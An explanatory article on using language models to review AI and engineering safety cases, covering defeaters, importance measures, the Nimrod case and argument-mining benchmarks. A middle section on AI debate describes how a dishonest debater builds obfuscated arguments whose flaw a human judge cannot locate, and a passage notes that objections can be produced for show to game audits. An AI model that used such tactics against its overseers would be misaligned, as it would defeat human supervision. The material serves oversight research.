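# Using language models to find the weakest assumption in a safety case

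## Safety cases and the assumptions they rest on

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, and since 2024 developers of advanced AI models have started writing them too. A regulator, an auditor or a company board reads the case before deciding whether the system may go into service. Every safety case rests on assumptions, some of them unwritten, and a single false one can invalidate the conclusion. Human reviewers have traditionally looked for the dangerous assumptions, but the work is slow and depends heavily on the reviewer's experience, so safety engineers and AI researchers have started to try language models on it.

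*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Other British industries followed after disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its own methods meet it, whereas older regulation prescribed the methods. This suits industries that change quickly, but it also means that the operator, who has the most to gain from approval, writes the argument.

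*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The reader should presume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about security and reliability.

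### A drone battery as an example

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, work with part of a safety case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. A simplified argument for it could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is full enough at take-off | A reading from the battery monitor | The monitor's reading matches the real charge |
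| The battery is healthy | A self-diagnostic test with no faults | A battery that passes the test will deliver its charge in flight |
| The mission is short enough for that charge | The flight plan, and power use on test flights | The mission will use power at the rate the test flights did |
| The pilot will know if the charge runs low | A test of the radio link to the ground | A link that works at the test site will work along the route |

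A warrant is the reason why the evidence supports the claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) take the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, and observe that people often leave the warrant implicit. A real safety case might show only the first two columns of this table. A fifth warrant, that the four sub-claims together cover everything that matters, has no row in the table. For example, all four sub-claims may be true and the drone could still fall because its battery came loose in flight.

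### Three notations

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram because a long argument in prose is hard to check. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly devised in the 1990s, starts with a goal at the top, uses "strategies" to break it into smaller goals, and ends with "solutions" that point to the evidence. The consultancy Adelard describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that the argument itself does not support. The notation has a symbol for assumptions, but analysts can use it only for those they have thought of.

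Adelard developed the second notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete", an example from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. An argument node explains how the evidence, or smaller claims, support the claim above it.

In Eliminative Argumentation, the analyst instead writes down reasons why the claim might be false and tries to eliminate them one at a time. Goodenough and his co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University took from Francis Bacon the principle that confidence in a claim grows as reasons for doubting it are eliminated. Their measure of confidence depends on how many of the identified doubts the analyst has eliminated, but this count does not show whether the remaining doubts are trivial or fatal.

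### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. Goodenough and colleagues write the basic form of a safety argument as

*if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …*

where E is the evidence, C is the claim and R, S and T are defeaters. They stress the dots at the end, because nobody ever has the complete list. Defeaters come in three kinds, which the battery can illustrate:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself false. The battery comes loose during the flight, for instance.
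- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing but breaks its link to the claim. Two one-minute test flights may have used little power, and that does not show that the battery will last for eight minutes.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. If the battery monitor is out of calibration, a reading of "full" is worth little.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because better evidence does not remove them. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the example of a program that its developers call reliable because an automatic scan of the code found no errors. The tool may have missed something, or part of the code may not have been scanned. But even if the scan was perfect, the program may still contain timing errors or mistakes in the specification, which no scan of that type can detect.

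Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method gives defeaters a central role. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means confidence that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach this through logical soundness, probability, debate between opposing views, and the remaining risks. The method restricts an argument to five types of step and requires a written justification for each step.

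*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that lets a reviewer attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of a safety case diagram. Until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a minor residual risk, the software marks that part as unsupported, along with the claims above it, up to the top claim. An open doubt about a detail therefore has the same effect on the diagram as one about the whole design. The software checks only that the pieces of the argument fit together. People must still judge whether a doubt really damages the step it points to, and according to the paper, no calculation can settle which part of a contested case needs changing.

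### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. About eighteen months earlier, the aircraft's original manufacturers had completed a safety case that concluded it was safe.

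Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry judged it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) adds that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated when the ministry signed off the work during a PowerPoint session. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case.

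This rested on the unexamined assumption, shared by the people involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety, because the airframe was ageing, crews were flying it harder than before, and fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists the same mistake among its common fallacies, with the example of a drone considered "safe" because its last 100 flights went well.

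Gohar and Lutz treat the Nimrod safety case as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors set out to show that the aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe. Bloomfield and his co-authors recommend deliberately searching for defeaters to guard against this.

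The analysis did address the danger to some extent. According to Army Technology, the leader of the project team later said that an explosion in that bay had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Haddon-Cave made a related complaint that military safety cases in general gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. A longer list of hazards would not have fixed that. The safety case was also only one of seven factors, spanning three decades, that he identified, so a better one might not have saved the aircraft, but he considered it the best chance to catch the fault.

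### How the idea reached AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to 2024, and name papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues as its starting points. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research programme that same year. It noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for more capable models, and that Google DeepMind had similarly included a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team tries to break the safeguards). AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and it proposed starting with sketches.

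Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tries. Experts set "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and tests show that the model falls short of them. This assumes that the experts drew the lines in the right places, that the tests brought out everything the model can do, and that better prompting and further training after release will not carry the model over a line. The sketch addresses the last assumption explicitly, with a safety margin and a promise to write a new case once progress has used up the margin.

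Experience in aviation suggests that premises about the outside world deserve the most suspicion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a system against its specification. They trace the failures to an earlier stage, where engineers decide which dangers the safety requirements must cover. In their example, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. That stage is harder for a general-purpose AI model because its developer does not know where customers will use it.

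### Safety arguments in ordinary prose

AI companies publish much of their safety material in forms other than an explicit safety case. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report, such as those from Anthropic, presents an argument about how much catastrophic risk the developer's models pose. A scaling policy, or safety framework, applies to the whole company. It names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and specifies what the company will do when a model crosses one.

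All of these contain arguments, but the reader has to work them out. For example, a scaling policy might allow release when a model scores below a threshold. The score is the evidence, and "safe to release" is the claim. The warrant is that models below the threshold cannot cause unacceptable harm, and the policy may never justify it. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case built on such a policy would have to justify the warrant, since showing that the company followed its own rules is not enough.

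A person or model testing a safety case written in prose must first reconstruct its argument. Two careful readers may do this differently. One may think a premise is missing because they mistook the sentence stating it for background, while the other includes it. Some objections will therefore come from errors in the reconstruction, which makes results on prose documents harder to score than results on diagrams.

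### Three tasks for a reviewer

"Find the problems with this safety case" can mean three different things:

- List objections. For the battery, the reviewer might mention wind, a faulty monitor, pilot error and a lost radio link. One can score the list against the objections that experts raised.
- Find unstated premises. Here the reviewer has to name something that the argument needs and its text does not contain, such as the assumption that a mission uses power at the same rate as a test flight.
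- Say which premise matters most. The reviewer has to compare the premises and pick the one whose failure would do most damage to the conclusion. Scoring this requires a definition of "most", and several compete.

Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at the others. Someone who lists forty objections may well include the fatal one without marking it as more serious than the rest. Someone who ranks only the stated premises will miss a weaker one that the safety case leaves unstated.

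AISI points out that finding no faults is evidence of safety only if there is good reason to trust the search, for example because the red team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. The same applies when a language model reads a safety case and reports no serious flaw.

### Do safety cases help?

Supporters say that writing the argument out makes it easier to challenge. Buhl and colleagues expect it to reveal gaps in a developer's risk assessment and hidden assumptions in existing safety frameworks. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective. Even Haddon-Cave, after the Nimrod inquiry, called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house and renamed "risk cases" to discourage people from presuming safety. Haddon-Cave (2009) reports in *Nimrod Review* that the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations,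 including a new approach to safety cases, although Feakins and co-authors say that it later rejected risk cases.

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson answer that good safety cases are very hard to write and review, so in practice safety cases give false assurance. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about AI companies. He expects writing safety cases to have bad effects on researchers' thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk from the start of development, but they criticize AI safety cases for tending to begin when the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case.

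Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive proof that they work. Such proof is hard to get because severe accidents are rare. How well a safety case works seems to depend heavily on who reads it. Kelly, who invented Goal Structuring Notation, warned that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to challenge its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing.

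Language models might help fill that gap, but challenges to a safety case can also be made just for show. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers still handle defeaters in an ad hoc way, often without recording how serious each one is or why they dismissed it. Developers can exploit this to game an audit and project false confidence. A model could make that easier by producing dozens of minor objections, each with a ready answer.

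## What makes one assumption the weakest

The weakest assumption in a safety case could be the one most likely to be false, the one whose failure would most weaken the conclusion, or the one most worth checking. These are often the same assumption, but when they differ, several answers could be right, so anyone who tests a language model on this task has to choose a definition first.

### Three definitions

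The simplest definition of the weakest assumption is the premise with the lowest estimated probability of being true. This definition ignores how the argument uses the premise. A doubtful premise does little to weaken the argument if another can take its place.

Reliability engineers have a measure that allows for this. They want to know how much each component matters to a machine, and Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, explains that this should depend on where the component sits in the system as well as on how reliable it is. The measure that Birnbaum proposed in 1969 is a partial derivative. For an argument, let *h* be the probability that the conclusion holds and *pᵢ* the probability that premise *i* is true. The Birnbaum importance of the premise is then

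*I(i) = ∂h/∂pᵢ*

A value of 0.5 means that raising the premise's probability by one percentage point raises the conclusion's probability by half a point. If the premises are independent, the value is also the probability that premise *i* is decisive, meaning that the conclusion holds if the premise is true and fails if it is false.

The premise most worth investigating depends on the decision the safety case is meant to inform. Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites versions of the idea from 1959 onwards. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, point out that this value is meaningful in absolute terms, so an engineer can say that removing the uncertainty about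 one factor is worth 5,000 euros, whereas other sensitivity measures only rank the factors. Borgonovo and Plischke (2021), in *Probabilistic sensitivity measures as information value*, note that sensitivity measures can rank the same inputs differently, and propose that the rankings should match the value of information.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety case claims that a drone will land safely if its battery runs low. It has three premises, with invented probabilities:

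| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: After a warning, the pilot has time to land | 0.99 |
| B: The monitor on board will give a warning | 0.9 |
| C: The ground station will give a warning | 0.9 |

The conclusion needs A and at least one of B and C, a logical shape that a published Google DeepMind safety case shares. If B and C fail independently, the probability that the argument holds is

*h = a × [1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)] = 0.99 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.9801*

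so the risk that it fails is 1.99%. B and C are the least probable premises, each ten times as likely to be false as A. The sensitivities are the other way round:

*∂h/∂a = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) = 0.99*

*∂h/∂b = a × (1 − c) = 0.099*

The conclusion is ten times more sensitive to A than to B, because B affects it only when C, the backup, has failed. Without C, the least probable premise would also have the highest Birnbaum importance, as it does whenever a conclusion needs all its premises and they are independent.

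To work out what is worth investigating, suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit the flights. Granting the permit gains 1 unit if the conclusion is true and loses 20 if it is false, while refusing it gains and loses nothing. For simplicity, suppose also that the conclusion is false whenever the argument fails, though in reality a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The regulator should grant the permit if the risk of a false conclusion is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Here the risk is 1.99%, so the regulator should grant it.

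Finding out for certain whether A is true is worth 0.20 units, since there is a 1% chance of avoiding a loss of 20. Finding out about B is worth 0.13, since there is a 10% chance that B is false, which would raise the risk to 10.9% and lead the regulator to refuse. Checking A is still worth more, though by much less than its sensitivity suggests. If A's probability were 0.9999, the conclusion would still be most sensitive to A, at 0.99, but checking A would be worth only 0.002 units, against 0.11 for B, so the regulator should investigate B.

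If wrongly granting the permit caused a loss of only 5 units, information about B would have no value, because the regulator would grant the permit whatever the answer. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) makes the general criticism that importance measures do not show whether an event can change the decision. Its alternative combines importance with the threshold for acceptable risk.

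### The premise nobody wrote down

The calculation assumed that B and C fail independently. Now suppose that the monitor and the ground station take their readings from the same voltage sensor, and that there is a 5% chance that a fault in it will silence both warnings. B and C each keep their overall probability of 0.9, so each has a further 5.3% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The probability that both fail is

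*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053*

instead of 0.01. The risk that the argument fails rises from 1.99% to about 6.2%.

A, B and C are as probable as before, but the regulator should now refuse the permit. Checking A is now worthless, because even if A were certain the risk would be 5.3%, still above the limit. Checking the sensor is worth about 0.7 units. Independence was the premise that mattered, and ranking the three written premises would have missed it under any of the definitions.

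Safety engineers call B and C the "legs" of a multi-legged argument. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares such an argument to a machine with a backup, which we would expect to be more reliable than either part alone. How much more reliable the argument is depends on how often its legs fail together. In the drone example, the risk would be 1% if B and C never failed together and 10.9% if they always did.

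Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend writing this kind of premise into the diagram as a "sideclaim", a condition that a step of the argument needs in order to be sound. In their example, engineers are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from automatic analysis of the code, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods are independent, the doubts multiply (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and confidence is 99.5%. If the engineers are only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the methods are independent, confidence drops to 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone, because the calculation treats any failure of independence as the loss of all support. This estimate is too pessimistic, but a reviewer can see from it which premise the extra confidence came from.

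### Why the numbers are hard to get

The probabilities in the drone example are made up, and those in real safety cases are often not much better. A new AI model has no long record of failures, so most of the figures have to come from expert judgement. They also have to be very precise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes using language models as a panel of experts to estimate such probabilities. It examines a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks with just seven components. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim required about 99.3% confidence in every component. People probably can't tell 99.3% from 98% by judgement, but 98% for each component would give only 87% confidence in the main claim.

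The method of combining confidences in sub-claims matters at least as much as the confidences themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby take three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and apply several formulas, each suited to a different relationship between the sub-claims. The results range from 0.55, with no assumption about how the doubts are related, to 0.997, if each sub-claim supports the conclusion separately and the doubts are independent. They no longer recommend their earlier methods for general use, because those methods gave very low confidence for almost any large argument and took little account of its structure.

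The whole calculation may also be wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses a political forecast that has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, according to the model behind it. Political scientists build bad models, and programmers make mistakes, far more often than once in a billion times, so nobody should be that confident in the forecast. The 1.99% in the drone example is likewise a risk inside the argument, so it doesn't include the faulty sensor, which was outside it.

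Some safety researchers reject such numbers as false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals at low temperatures. They also mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. They still think the numbers can help engineers weigh cost against confidence at different levels of risk and see how confidence is spread across an argument. For complicated arguments, they suggest modelling how the premises depend on each other and using the model to answer "what if" questions, where the relationships can matter more than the exact values. A language model could help with such questions even if its probabilities were poor, as long as it identified which premises depend on each other.

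### Confirmation measures

A reviewer can often judge a piece of evidence without knowing how probable the claim is. The reviewer asks whether the evidence is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

*log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]*

where E is the evidence and C the claim. The result is zero if the evidence is equally likely either way, in which case it supports nothing. For example, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would also have scored low because the testers prompted it badly.

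The measure can expose a weakness that a high overall confidence hides. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, also with invented numbers, a program that passes its tests has a 99.49% probability of being correct, but their figures imply that the probability was already 98.5% before the tests. A correct program would pass 98.5% of the time and a faulty one 33% of the time, so a correct program is only about three times as likely to pass. Much of this weakness comes from the argument's assumption that the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether the program's output is right, is itself correct. When the engineers also require evidence that the specification is easy to test, the chance of a faulty program passing falls to 13%.

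Good's measure applies only to the link between one claim and its evidence, so it does not rank the premises of an argument. It also requires evidence, which an unstated premise usually lacks.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a reviewer who is sure that an argument is wrong may be unable to find the faulty premise. Barnes and Christiano ran into this while testing debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge (*Debate update*, 2020). Their debaters and judges were people, and many of the questions were about physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest opponent could not locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

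Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick mathematical test proves that it has prime factors, although finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

Both debaters know that one of the first two statements is false. If the honest debater could always say which, they could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the argument looks different from an honest one. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, the debater repeatedly picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer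 is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater has several false claims but doesn't know which they are.

Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments. Less than half of each already came to around 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. They concluded that one can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check step by step, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong.

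Large safety cases can depend on many premises at once, though they are not usually meant to deceive. The best answer a model can give when reviewing one may be that something is wrong and every premise is slightly suspect. That answer would be useful to a regulator, but it would score zero on a test that asks for the weakest premise.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. They give the two debaters different jobs:

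1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims that would support it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a statement simple enough for a human to judge.

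The prover earns points for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities, but only if it correctly says whether each estimate is too high or too low. Suppose a dishonest prover has hidden one false sub-claim among ten but does not know which it is, and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely choose a true sub-claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and gain little, so the estimator can defeat the argument without finding the false one.

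An honest prover can win only if it can answer every sub-claim correctly and the argument is "stable", meaning that small errors about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

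By the same definition, ρ is 2 for the drone argument, which fails only if A is false or B and C are both false. It would be 3 if the argument needed A, B and C all to be true, and 100 for an argument that needs every one of 100 premises. The number of debates needed to train the models grows with ρ, and when the conclusion needs every sub-claim, the method is no better than picking sub-claims to check at random. Large parts of many safety cases have that structure.

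If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat it when it is false, but an honest prover may lose even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but constructs it using the true answers, so in practice developers would have to train one and hope that it comes close. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

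### How to score a reviewer

No single score measures how well a model lists objections, finds unstated premises and ranks premises by importance. Suppose a safety case has 20 premises, and experts agree that four are flawed. A model objects to ten premises, including three of those four. To test ranking, the experts also name the weakest premise in each of 20 similar safety cases.

| Score | What it measures | Example | By chance |
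|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the real flaws that the model found | 3 of 4 (75%) | 50% |
| Precision | Share of the model's objections that were real flaws | 3 of 10 (30%) | 20% |
| Top-ranked accuracy | How often the model's first choice was the weakest premise | 9 of 20 cases (45%) | 5% |
| Stability | How often repeated runs gave the same first choice | 8 of 10 runs (80%) | Low |

The last column is the chance baseline, the score of a reviewer who picks premises at random. Without it, 75% recall looks much better than it is, because objecting to ten of the 20 premises at random would find half of the flaws on average. A model that objected to every premise would have perfect recall. Small tests can also mislead, since a reviewer who guessed at random on 20 safety cases would have about a 1 in 13 chance of naming the weakest premise in three or more.

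Because there is no list of unstated premises to pick from at random, a tester can instead take objections that the model wrote for a different safety case and count how many match the unstated premises of this one. The count shows how much of the model's score comes from generic objections that would fit almost any safety case.

All of these scores except stability depend on the experts' list. A model may find a real flaw that the experts missed, and precision will count it as a mistake unless someone checks. For the top-ranked premise, the experts need to use the same definition of "weakest" as the model, since in the drone example one of them might reasonably say B and another A. Testers can measure how far two experts agree with Cohen's kappa:

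*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two experts agree on 70% of their judgements and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.4. If experts agree no better than that, a model's low score may be due as much to an unreliable answer key as to the model's mistakes.

Stability matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest using a model's repeated answers to measure its uncertainty, and a reviewer could do the same with rankings. If a model picks seven different premises as the weakest in ten runs, a regulator should not rely on any one of them. Agreement between runs does not make the answer right, because a model that always chose the first premise on the page would also be stable.

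## Benchmark tests of finding unstated premises

Computer scientists in the field of argument mining were working on unstated premises long before anyone tried language models on safety cases. They build programs that identify the claims and reasons in ordinary text, and which reasons support or attack which claims. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give the example of someone who says that it is raining, so you should take an umbrella. The unstated premise, or warrant, is that it is bad to get wet.

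### Why there is rarely one right answer

Most arguments have several possible completions. Suppose a safety case says that a drone flew 20 test missions on a full charge, so a full charge is enough for its delivery route. Any of these premises would fill the gap:

| Possible missing premise | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|
| The delivery route takes no more power than the test missions did | Engineers can check it, for example by measuring the wind along the route |
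| A charge that is enough for 20 missions is enough for any mission | Little, since it is plainly false and the authors probably never meant it |
| If the drone flew 20 test missions on a full charge, a full charge is enough for the delivery route | None, since it only restates the argument |

A premise like the one in the last row can be added to any argument. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" to arguments that would otherwise not be logically valid. A benchmark that checked only for validity would always give this sentence full marks. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore treats validity as a mechanical check that a reconstruction is complete. The argumentation scheme, a common pattern of reasoning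 such as an analogy or an appeal to an expert, determines what an annotator may add.

People also fill the same gap differently. Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, hired three annotators to write the premises that connect 500 pairs of claims. On average, the annotators' answers shared only 32% of their words, though different words can express the same premise. For one pair of claims about marijuana and crime, one annotator wrote six premises and another wrote one. They also disagreed about how many pairs matched at all. One annotator judged that 14.5% did not, and another put the figure at 1.2%. Scoring against a single premise per argument will therefore count some good answers as wrong.

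### Early tests

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a program can choose which of two warrants, or unstated premises, connects a reason to a claim. Its 1,970 questions are based on readers' comments on New York Times debates. Crowd workers took a reason and a claim, and wrote a warrant under which the reason would support the opposite claim. The workers then changed that warrant as little as possible to make it support the original claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The program has to choose between "other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "all other search engines redirect to Google".

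People scored 79.8% on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning scored 90.9%. The best program scored 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

Two years later BERT, an early language model, reached 77%, but Niven and Kao found that it still scored up to 71% when given only the two warrants, without the reason or the claim. Certain words in the warrants helped predict the answer. When only one warrant contained "not", for example, that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the answer reversed, so that these words no longer favoured either answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%.

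Current models have surpassed these results. Ryu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, scores 71.7% without training on the task. The slightly larger Qwen3-8B scored 92.6% after training on it, above the average for people trained in reasoning. The higher score may overstate the model's ability, because training on these questions may teach a model to use the same cue words that BERT used. Training models to reconstruct whole arguments also seems to help. It raised the score of a trained 4B model from 86.5% to 90.8%.

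Researchers had meanwhile moved from having models choose the missing premise to having them write it. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (2021) trained BART, another early language model, to do this, and got the best results by giving it extra common-sense knowledge.

### Writing the missing premise

Ryu and his co-authors built a system that reconstructs an argument in full:

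1. A language model lists the argument's premises, stated and unstated, and its conclusion.
2. The model translates the list into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the premises imply the conclusion.
3. A model acting as judge compares the result with the original text. It checks whether the premises are accurate, whether an essential one is missing and whether any are unnecessary.
4. If the reconstruction fails a check, the model tries again.

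One study reconstructed 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and text written by language models. The reconstructions had about eight premises each. GPT-5.2 classified 41% of these premises as unstated in the original text.

Models asked for a reconstruction without the checks often gave premises that did not imply the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid argument 61% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 52% of the time with reasoning off and 81% at its highest reasoning setting. The full system scored 100%, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the system sends invalid reconstructions back for another attempt and can always add a premise that restates the argument.

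Faithfulness to the original is a better test. Excluding ties, the judge preferred GPT-5.2's unaided reconstructions to the full system's in 49% of comparisons, so the two performed about equally. A human expert agreed with the judge on 89% of a sample of 120 comparisons. These comparisons do not measure the share of essential premises that a model finds. The closest figure comes from the system before the researchers added the detailed checks in step 3, when 20% of its reconstructions lacked a premise essential to the conclusion and 48% contained unnecessary premises.

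Other researchers use logic to test whether a generated premise helps a claim follow from a reason. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), the model DeepSeek v3.2 writes a chain of one to three premises leading from a reason to a claim, and software translates the chain into logical formulas. For comparison, the model also writes unhelpful premises that leave the claim unsupported or contradict it. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, use a similar method to explain why one statement supports or contradicts another, and test it on a collection of short argumentative texts. Their method is meant for cases where people already know how the two statements are related, whereas a safety reviewer still has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

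### Critical questions

A model can also challenge an argument by asking questions about it. Suppose someone says, "I didn't use sunscreen yesterday and I was fine, so you don't need it today." A critic could ask whether today's weather is like yesterday's, or whether the two people have similar skin. Each of these critical questions points to an unstated premise. Other critical questions ask for evidence or for the definition of a word, so a test of critical questions mostly measures how well a model lists objections.

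Blanca Calvo Figueras and Rodrigo Agerri proposed the task in *Critical Questions Generation* (2024). Models at the time often wrote questions that were too general, or that tested reading comprehension without challenging anything. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from US election debates, a BBC radio programme about moral questions, a discussion of airline rules and Reddit. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled about 5,000 questions on these passages, counting a question as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage. Agreement between two annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54.

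Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 57% of its questions useful on average, and the weakest model scored 42%. The reference questions for the same passages came from textbook templates and an older model, Llama 3, and 43% of them were useful. Some models relied on a formula. Half of the questions from two Qwen models were about either how the speaker addressed some related matter or what evidence the speaker gave for a claim. Such questions would fit almost any argument, including almost any safety case.

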